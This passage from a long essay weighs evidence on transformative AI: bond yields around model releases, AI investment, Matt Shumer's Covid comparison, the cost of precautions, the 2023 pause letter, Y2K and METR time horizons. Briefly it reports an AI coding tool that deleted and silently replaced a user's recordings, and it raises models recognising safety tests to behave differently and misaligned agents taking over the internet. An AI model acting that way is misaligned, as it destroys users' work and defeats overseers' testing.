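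Taken literally, the formula implies that a real rate of 2.95 per cent reflects expected growth of just under 2 per cent, with no risk of extinction, but it predicts the level of rates poorly. Chow and colleagues' model gave 2.8 per cent for 2022 even with no prospect of transformative AI, well above the actual rate. The change in rates since then is more informative. The thirty-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points, somewhat more than their model adds for a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. If AI explained the whole rise, investors would have gone from more or less ignoring the possibility to taking it quite seriously.

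AI probably explains much less than that. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows big jumps in TIPS yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran. In August TipsWatch attributed most of the year's rise to an inflation shock. TIPS protect their owners against inflation, but real yields can still rise if investors expect the central bank to respond by raising interest rates. In Chinn (2026), *Is It Real?*, the rise in ten-year yields since late February appears mostly in the real rate.

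AI can also raise yields even if no one expects it to transform the world. In July, TipsWatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026) named heavy borrowing by the government and by companies building AI as one cause of the rise in yields. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which pushes up interest rates, just as borrowing to build railways would.

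The productivity boom of the 1990s lasted about eight years and left output per hour 14 per cent above its earlier trend, according to Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026). Yields on thirty-year TIPS reached 4.40 per cent between 1998 and 2001, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), although they were more volatile because so few of these bonds existed. Klein thinks real rates are now lower than they should be if new technology is about to produce another sustained boom. The 1990s boom was far smaller than the industrial revolution, so it is hard to read today's yields as a confident forecast of transformative AI.

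### How yields respond to new models

One way to separate the effect of AI on bond yields from the effects of tariffs and wars is to look at how yields change around the release of new models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. By July 2026, their sample had grown to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in yields from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it. Labs often show models to outside testers early, so some investors may hear about them before the public does.

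Yields on both TIPS and ordinary bonds fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that a result as extreme as the one in the shorter window would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The figure for the longer window was 13 per cent, which is weak evidence on its own.

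The pattern was clearer when the releases were grouped by how AI forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' median date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell substantially around the 17 but showed no clear change around the 13. For ten-year TIPS in the shorter window, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast date and the change in yield was 0.61, so the more the forecast moved earlier, the more yields tended to fall.

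With only 30 dates, a few unusual weeks could distort the results. GPT-4, for example, came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But removing any one date barely changed the results, and removing two or three did not change their direction, though it sometimes changed their statistical significance. The evidence that investors respond to AI news is therefore reasonably good, but their response is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

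If we apply the simple theory anyway, each release lowered the annual growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points, lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction, or abundance so great that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points, or did some of both. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi call such estimates surprisingly large. The second fall seems impossible as the whole explanation, because the yearly chance would have had to start at 2.9 per cent or more, and the entire thirty-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent at the time.

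A more plausible explanation is that the gains from AI go to a minority. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, the people who buy safe bonds don't own the AI companies. Good news about AI makes the owners richer and the bond buyers more worried about their wages, so the bond buyers save more. Growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result through a different mechanism, in which the rich get richer and lend more because they save more of what they have.

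Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that wealthy people's expectations should dominate because they count for more in financial markets, and that growth of 30 per cent would almost certainly leave most people better off. Maresca's model shows that this argument is not decisive, but the model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. His earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that a race to own capital before AI arrives could raise one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent.

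Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue instead, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth would bring in more tax and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept less interest on it. But if that were the main reason, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change in it. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. This fits the idea that it matters who gets the gains, since a company keeps less of the profit from a model it gives away.

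All of these explanations assume that investors are paying attention. They also weaken the original test, because low yields could mean either that investors expect ordinary growth or that they expect a boom from which most savers won't benefit. They weaken the test for extinction less. A risk that everyone will die raises real rates in every model Chow and colleagues reviewed, so low yields are still some evidence that investors don't expect extinction.

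### Spending on chips and data centres

Companies' spending on AI is even harder to reconcile with inattention. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the world's AI infrastructure, and their combined capital spending was 155 billion dollars in 2022, before the boom had properly begun. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) found that their later spending makes sense only if the companies expect long-term economic growth to average about 7 per cent a year, with a great deal of risk around it.

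Their model also helps explain why yields are not higher. In it, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because so much risk makes people save more. When the aversion is 1, a version of Chow and colleagues' formula includes this effect by subtracting half the variance of growth from the real rate. Suppose AI raised expected growth from 2 to 4 per cent but made it so uncertain that its standard deviation was 20 percentage points. The variance would be 0.2² = 0.04. Half of that is 2 percentage points, which would cancel the rise in expected growth and leave the real rate unchanged.

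The weak point of this method is its assumption that the companies have calculated correctly. They may be spending because they fear falling behind one another, or they may be mistaken, as railway and telecoms investors have been. Even if they are right, they may not be betting on a transformed world. A company that spends a trillion dollars, wants a return of 15 per cent a year and has to replace its equipment every five years needs to earn about 350 billion dollars a year, a little over 1 per cent of American output. An industry of that size would be among the largest ever built, but it would fit easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will matter as much as electricity.

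### What economists expect

Economists have mostly forecast less change than AI researchers have. In one survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median economist expected human-level machine intelligence after 2070 and the median AI researcher expected it before 2050, though the answers depended on how the question was worded. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect global growth over the next decade. Of those who replied, 36 per cent expected no change and 64 per cent chose an increase to between 4 and 6 per cent, though many in the second group commented that they expected a smaller increase.

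These surveys predate most of the progress that has changed people's minds about AI. More recent work tends to set out several possible futures instead of choosing one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, considers modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. With an aversion of 1, that would raise the real interest rate by less than half a percentage point, even if investors were certain it would happen and expected it to last. Bond yields would therefore be nearly useless for telling this future from one in which AI had no effect.

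### Whether investors could act on what they believe

Prices reflect people's beliefs only if those people can trade on them. Few traders can hold a bet for thirty years, but they don't need to, because a bet against bonds pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. A fund of long-term bonds loses about 20 per cent of its value for every percentage point that yields rise. Someone who bet against such a fund at the end of 2022 would have gained roughly 27 per cent by August 2026, before the costs of holding the position, though probably for reasons that had little to do with AI. But yields could just as easily have fallen for three years before rising, and a trader who has borrowed to make the bet may run out of money before being proved right.

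Extinction is a stranger thing to bet on, because if an AI kills everyone overnight, nobody can collect the winnings. Chow and colleagues answer that you could still profit by borrowing. If you thought humanity had an even chance of dying out next year and could borrow ten dollars at no interest, you would expect to repay only five on average. You would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100 per cent. They also cite evidence that people plan around how long they expect to live. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

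But those people had a diagnosis or a treatment, while someone who has read an alarming essay about AI has neither. Ordinary people also can't borrow at the rates governments pay, and few would spend their pension because of a forecast that is probably wrong. If only a small group expects extinction, its members could all borrow as much as they can without affecting bond yields.

People may also value extra money as much after a boom as before it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar would soon matter less, but if it also invented a treatment for ageing, people would have a strong reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues concede that new goods could in theory keep real rates from rising, though only when people expect AI to go well.

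The last difficulty is that markets may not notice such things in time. Chow and colleagues' favourite example is from 1954, when lithium producers' shares rose by 461 per cent after the first hydrogen bomb tests, although the government had not disclosed that the bombs contained lithium. The economist Armen Alchian worked out the ingredient from share prices alone. But a few well-informed people could have moved the share prices of a few small companies. To price in transformative AI, investors in one of the world's largest markets would have to agree about something that has never happened. In early 2020, they were slow to price in even Covid, which was only weeks away.

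## The comparison with the weeks before Covid, and the cost of false alarms

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer used the slow reaction to Covid to warn people about AI. His essay "Something Big Is Happening", which Fortune ran in shortened form as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), asks readers to think back to February 2020, when someone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in odd corners of the internet. About three weeks later, he writes, the whole world had changed. Shumer believes AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. By X's count, which is not always reliable, the essay had 73 million views within two days, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of a New York magazine interview.

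### What Shumer claimed

Shumer's main evidence is his own work. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find it finished, the AI having written tens of thousands of lines of code, clicked through the app and fixed the faults. He says his company no longer needs him for technical work, and that lawyers, accountants, doctors and almost everyone else who works at a screen will soon have the same experience. He reports that the people building AI expect this in one to five years. His original essay added that "less" was more likely, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, but Fortune's version leaves this out.

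Shumer has a commercial interest in the subject. He runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant, and invests in other AI companies. His essay also invites readers to follow him for advice on which model to use. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* quotes an editor who dismissed the essay as "word salad" from someone with a stake in AI hype. Shumer's interest is a reason to check his claims but doesn't show they are false, and the subscriptions he recommends come from other companies.

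The psychologist Gary Marcus checked Shumer's claims in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He objects that Shumer gives no data on how often the finished apps contain errors. Shumer calls the apps "usually perfect", but the journalist Kelsey Piper found the same kind of tool perfect on some days and maddening on others. It once deleted all the recordings of English sounds that she had permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones. Marcus adds that other people could not reproduce the results Shumer had claimed for his own earlier model.

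Marcus nevertheless agrees that coding models had recently improved a great deal. He also cites a study by the evaluation group METR in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, but that finding was already out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models did speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data showed, because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. So Shumer had noticed a real change in programming, but his essay offers much less evidence about other jobs.

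### Why early 2020 was deceptive

An epidemic can look trivial shortly before it becomes a disaster. If cases double every three days, there are seven doublings in three weeks, and 100 cases become

100 × 2⁷ = 12,800.

In a city of 10 million, about 12,800 cases is still only one person in 780, so most residents won't know anyone who is ill. Three more weeks at the same growth rate would bring the total to 1.6 million, or one person in six. Somebody who judged the danger by looking around would have felt safe for half of that time.

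Delay also leads to many more cases. Suppose the city can slow the epidemic so that cases double every six days instead of every three. If it does this at the start, it will have 12,800 cases after six weeks. If it waits three weeks before doing the same, it will have about 145,000 by that date, more than eleven times as many. The people who call for action at the start can point to only 100 cases, and will look as if they are overreacting.

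Coogan objects in *AI Is Not Covid* that infections did not keep growing exponentially but followed an S-curve, because a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. That is true, but it doesn't help someone deciding how to respond in February 2020. Early figures can't show when the curve will level off, as in the quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis, and most of the harm comes before then.

The difference in growth rates is a more serious problem for the comparison. Shumer relied on METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the 128-fold increase that took the virus three weeks would take AI about four years. Also, every infection did or risked some harm, but a model's ability to do longer tasks doesn't harm anyone's career until an employer uses the model.

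### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a virus, AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules to spread, as Pavón argues in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which began piloting an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and didn't finish introducing it until 2023. Weeks also cites a survey of chief executives in which 56 per cent of companies investing in AI had seen no return from it.

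Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Kahn argues that most professional work is harder to test than code, since "there are no compilers for law". When OpenAI asked experts to judge AI's work on a range of professional tasks, the experts agreed with one another only about 71 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them only 66 per cent of the time. A firm that can't reliably tell good work from bad will hesitate to let AI work unsupervised. Kahn adds that human checkers get complacent as errors become rarer, so better models don't entirely solve the problem. He still expects AI to transform knowledge work by 2029, and differs from Shumer mainly over whether AI will do whole jobs by then or help people do them.

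These obstacles are good evidence against a change as sudden as the first lockdowns, but they are less reassuring than they seem because slow institutions also delay retraining schemes, new laws and school reforms. If a company takes two years to adopt an AI assistant, a government may take longer to help the people the assistant replaces.

AI will also affect people much less evenly than Covid did. Almost anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everyone. Coogan considered his friends outside the technology industry and couldn't see what most of them should do about coding agents. Patients will still want a human surgeon to operate, and parents won't leave their children with a robot instead of a teacher. A commenter on Coogan's piece called AI "reverse COVID", because the people with the most hands-on, face-to-face jobs have the least to worry about. During the pandemic, nurses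 and shop assistants took the risk while office workers could work from home.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, are more concerned about the effect of the warning. They point out that Shumer complains that a few hundred researchers control the future, but then explains how anyone can build an app with a few sentences. They see AI as a tool that gives ordinary people more power, and they fear that an essay opening with a deadly pandemic will push legislators into restricting it. Shumer's practical advice is close to theirs, since he tells people to use AI for an hour a day, build up savings and teach their children to adapt. But they are right that an alarm can itself do harm, and anyone who raises one has to take that into account.

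### Shumer's predictions ten months later

Shumer wrote that AI might have the "capability for massive disruption" by the end of 2026, and that anything it could partly do in February it would do almost perfectly six months later. According to BestHub's *AI May Replace 50% of Entry‑Level White‑Collar Jobs in 1–5 Years*, in the full essay he also extrapolated METR's trend to predict AI that could work on its own for days within a year.

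The prediction about working for days has come true, at least in mathematics and programming. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours. But "almost perfectly" was too strong, because the models still fell well short of a recent human method in Epoch AI's October experiment.

There is little sign of massive disruption in the job market. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The drop looks better than it is, because the labour force shrank by a million while the number of unemployed people fell by 900,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). These figures imply that about 100,000 fewer people had jobs than a year before, which is almost no change in so large an economy.

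US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. This would ordinarily be a warning sign, but the country may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because its population is ageing and immigration has fallen, according to economists cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Welcome to the new zero’*. Some people may have stopped looking for work because of AI, and the unemployment rate would not count them. Even so, these figures look nothing like those from the spring of 2020.

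Shumer can fairly reply that he expected the effects to take "some time to ripple through the economy". Two days after publishing the essay, he told his interviewer that AI "may not affect" his readers "in a year". These caveats make his forecast easier to defend but weaken his comparison with Covid, because ten months after February 2020 it was obvious that the world had changed. He may still be right that people dismiss early signs too easily, but the comparison was wrong about how soon most of them would find out.

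### When it pays to act early

Shumer also has a defence that doesn't depend on his being right. "Even if there is a 20% chance of this happening", people deserve time to prepare, he says in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. Whether 20 per cent is enough depends on what the preparation costs and how much good it does. Suppose a loss *L* has probability *p*, and a precaution that costs *C* would remove a share *r* of it. The precaution is worth taking when

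*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Shumer advises spending an hour a day using AI for six months, or about 180 hours. Suppose an office worker would lose 200,000 dollars in future earnings if AI took over the job, and the practice would save a tenth of that. If the chance of AI taking over the job is 20 per cent, the practice is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 200,000 = 4,000 dollars. If the worker values an hour at 20 dollars and pays 20 dollars a month for a subscription, it costs 3,720 dollars, so the advice is just worth following. Below a probability of about 19 per cent it isn't, unless the worker enjoys the practice or finds it useful anyway. Buying extra tins of food in February 2020 was a much easier decision, because people could eat the food even if the virus never came.

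Most people who take sensible precautions against unlikely dangers will find that they didn't need them. If a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and the precaution is little enough trouble, people should act, even though the alarm will be false nine times out of ten. A false alarm is therefore not proof of bad judgement. The decision was sound if the estimated probability was reasonable at the time and the precaution was worth the trouble.

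Some precautions also do damage. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do society 100 units of harm, has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and would do half as much harm if companies slowed down. Slowing down then prevents 5 units of expected harm. If the companies would lose 3 units by slowing down, they should do it. But if the delay also held back medical advances worth 4 units, the total loss would be 7, and they shouldn't. Such delays matter personally to Anthropic's chief executive, who now supports slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

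A precaution that can wait is different again. Leave out the medical delay, so that slowing down now costs 3 units, saves 5 on average and has a net value of 2. Now suppose that within a year everyone will know whether the danger is real. If slowing down would still halve the loss then, waiting is better, because society pays only in the one case in ten where it needs to:

0.1 × (50 − 3) = 4.7.

But if slowing down a year later would remove only 20 per cent of the loss, waiting is worth 0.1 × (20 − 3) = 1.7, and acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the late precaution removes 23 per cent of the loss, so waiting can make sense even if the precaution loses half its effectiveness.

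Precautions against an epidemic lose their effectiveness within weeks, but an office worker can probably wait to prepare for AI until it starts to affect colleagues in the same profession. The calculation also assumes that the year of waiting brings a clear answer. If Yudkowsky is right that the signs of danger will stay open to dispute until very late, people who wait will lose time and learn little.

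The formula doesn't give the value of *p*, which is usually what people are arguing about. It does help identify precautions that are easy enough to be worth taking at almost any probability, such as the failure reports that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A long halt to AI development would require large sacrifices, so its supporters need much better evidence that the danger is real and that the halt would reduce it.

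### The pause that never came

The strongest historical example against the alarm is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published in March 2023. Its thousands of signatories asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety rules with outside experts. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No pause followed, companies trained far more powerful systems, and more than three and a half years later there has been no catastrophe.

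Some critics conclude that the letter was a false alarm and made people less willing to listen. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic" that peaked after the letters of 2023 and then caused a backlash. An architect of the European Union's AI Act came to think that its requirements might be too strict, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms. Weiss-Blatt also mocks proposals to ban models above a certain size, because one would have covered Llama 2, which seems harmless today.

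CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places AI in a long line of predicted disasters that never arrived, including mass famine and the exhaustion of the world's oil. It also includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, which it counts as a failed prediction because Covid killed 7 million over three years. This is an odd example, because a government that believed the exaggerated warning would have been better prepared than one that dismissed it.

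The warnings may also have lost some credibility because people who voiced such grave fears went on building the technology. Goudarzi (2023) asked why they did so in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By February 2026 Mashable had accused the industry of having a "Chicken Little" problem, according to TheWrap's *The AI Jobs Apocalypse Isn’t Here Yet, But the Panic Is Real*. Yet people have not stopped paying attention. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about superintelligence, the post drew more than 100 million views, even though more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. The views don't show that readers believed the warning.

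The letter gave no date for a catastrophe, so the lack of one is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 and another gave 1 per cent, and that you considered them equally likely to be right. Three years without a catastrophe are almost as likely on the first view as on the second, so the probability that the first forecaster is right falls only from 50 per cent to about 48. If the first had said 90 per cent, it would have fallen to about 9. The outcome therefore counts heavily against people who were confident of an early disaster, but hardly at all against people who thought it a small but serious risk.

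Amodei thinks the request came too early. He writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and studying them to learn how to control stronger systems was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the formula, he thinks *r* was close to zero in 2023 and is now large.

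This is a coherent reason for changing one's mind, though it was also convenient for a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI. The argument is much stronger for laboratory research than for laws and institutions, because inspectors, reporting rules and agreements between governments take years to set up, and people could have begun work on them without a dangerous model to study. Amodei himself says more time for public debate is "surely a good thing", which was just as true in 2023.

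Supporters of the letter can therefore describe the time since then as lost years. Amodei now worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet. If he is right, governments have about a year to do what they might have started more than three years ago. But the pause might not have helped much. Six months is a short time to build institutions, and companies could have kept buying chips during the pause and trained larger models as soon as it ended. The lost-years argument is most convincing when applied to the preparations the letter called for, not all of which required a pause.

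### The Year 2000 problem

A successful precaution makes the danger look exaggerated afterwards. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. Governments and companies spent years, and by common estimates hundreds of billions of dollars, finding and repairing such faults, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

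Many people decided that Y2K had been a hoax. Under the Techdirt article, one commenter was astonished that a "Y2K doom cult" still credited the repairs, while another recalled only that some programmers had made good money. But we would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much to repair, so we can't tell from the quiet alone which happened.

Y2K faults that programmers missed sometimes did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy prepared much less than Britain or the United States and had few serious problems. They may have depended less on computers, and they benefited from software that others had already repaired. Still, their experience suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

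Supporters of the pause letter can't use the Year 2000 defence, because nobody took the precaution they asked for. The world since 2023 is more like Italy, which did little to prepare for the Year 2000 problem and had few failures. But that problem had a fixed date, and the danger from AI doesn't. The defence may become relevant if companies do slow down and the next few years are uneventful, because the companies will then say they prevented the danger and critics will say it was imaginary.

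Engineers in the 1990s could avoid that argument by copying a system, setting its clock to 2000 and watching whether it failed before they spent money on repairs. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test a model without its usual safeguards in a sealed environment, and publish what it does before deciding how much to slow down. This works less well than turning a clock forward, because a capable model might recognise the test and behave differently.

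## The comparison with climate denial, and the reply that the alarm is hype

Unlike the Year 2000 problem, climate change had no fixed date, and people disputed it for decades while the evidence mounted. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks the left now treats AI as the right once treated climate change. "The deniers are us," he tells his own side in a 2026 essay. Bregman was 18 when Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, and he was furious with the people who refused to take climate change seriously.

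He remembers climate deniers giving ground one step at a time. First they said the planet wasn't warming, then that it was warming but people weren't the cause, then that the damage would be mild, and finally that it was bad but China was to blame and a remedy would cost too much. He thinks AI sceptics have retreated in the same way since 2021. They began by calling language models "stochastic parrots" that only imitate. Later they said models would never reason, then that no serious business used them, and then that businesses did use them but the whole thing was a bubble.

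Bregman doesn't show that the same people held these positions in turn. He attributes the first to well-known figures, including Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, but doesn't show that any of them later adopted the others. If a linguist said in 2023 that chatbots don't understand language, and a financial journalist says in 2026 that data-centre companies are overvalued, neither has abandoned an earlier position. The two opinions are also compatible, so one person could have held both from the start. Bender's position has hardly changed. Bregman says the early sceptics believed AI would soon "hit a wall", but the 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru and their colleagues coined the parrot phrase was mostly about energy use, biased data and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding, and it didn't predict that progress would stop.

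Reasonable people also change their position when the evidence is against it. Climate denial was objectionable because deniers kept changing their reasons while still concluding that nothing needed to be done. To support the comparison, Bregman would need to name people who did the same about AI.

### Pilots, bubbles and a moratorium

Bregman's best example of misinformation is a 2025 MIT report that became famous for the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail. Following Rob Wiblin, he answers that the 95 per cent includes the 80 per cent of companies that never ran a pilot, and that about a quarter of the rest succeeded within six months. His arithmetic matches the report, in which 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent, a quarter of those that ran a pilot, had put one to successful use.

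But he goes too far in saying that the 80 per cent had never piloted any AI. Those figures cover only specialised tools, and about 40 per cent of the organisations had deployed general ones such as ChatGPT. The MIT researchers encouraged the misreading by writing that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return". Even on the corrected figure, three in four pilots had not succeeded.

Bregman cites Anthropic's annualised revenue as evidence against a bubble. It rose from 1 billion dollars in January 2025 to 45 billion in May 2026. This is strong evidence that people want the product, but not that investors are paying a sensible price for AI companies, and Bregman accepts that some are probably overvalued. He adds that railway bubbles ruined investors but left useful tracks behind. That comparison is less reassuring for data centres, because their chips go out of date within a few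 years.

Bregman nevertheless opposes a halt. He argues that if California stops building data centres, Texas will build them, and that if democracies stop, autocracies will lead. He wants governments to hire more AI experts, negotiate treaties and, especially in Europe, build far more computing power. He calls the demand for a moratorium the left's version of climate denial, because it lets people avoid the subject by shouting no.

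This argument fits poorly with his comparison, because "others will do it if we don't" is very close to the last excuse on his list of climate excuses. His support for treaties also weakens it, since an agreement strong enough to restrain several countries could in principle include a pause. The argument is good against one country stopping alone but much weaker against a joint pause.

### How METR measures a time horizon

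Bregman's counterpart to Gore's carbon dioxide chart is METR's graph of AI time horizons, meaning the length of software tasks that AI can complete. He finds it scarier because the line is much steeper. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has made a similar comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that instruments measure directly, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate.

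METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 of them in the version it used for most of 2026, in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and that METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task counts as √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes long. Each AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

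ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *a* reflects how capable the AI is, and *b* how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50 per cent.

A success rate of one in two is low for most purposes. tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent, but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. On the curve through those two points, where *b* is about 0.56, GPT-5 would complete roughly 26 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours.

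The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work by itself. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than people. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem are therefore not a time horizon. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

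METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do someone's job for a day. The people it times are new to the task, so their speed is closer to a freelancer's than to that of someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that can't be scored automatically, and AI does worse on messy tasks.

### Bregman's figures and the latest ones

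Bregman gives a time horizon of 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. These are close to METR's own figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which lists GPT-4 at 3.6 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

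He then says that capabilities double every 3 months, which is faster than his own figures imply. A tenfold rise in a year is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. The ninefold rise from 40 minutes to 6 hours gives one every 3.8 months. METR does have a figure close to his, but only for the most recent models, and the period makes a large difference:

| Models included | Doubling time | What 12 hours becomes in a year |
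|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 43 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 83 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 209 hours |

The first row amounts to about one working week and the last to about five. METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the models since 2024 on its original set of tasks, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth.

In November 2026 METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Bregman's yearly figures imply almost exactly the same rate. He exaggerated the speed somewhat, but he was right that the trend had not slowed.

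The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. METR's earlier task set has 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, but METR has human timings for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In May it warned that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

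Nguyen and Fithian also compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes the rise from 4 to 40 minutes in Bregman's list less impressive than it looks. It does not affect the later rise to 6 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

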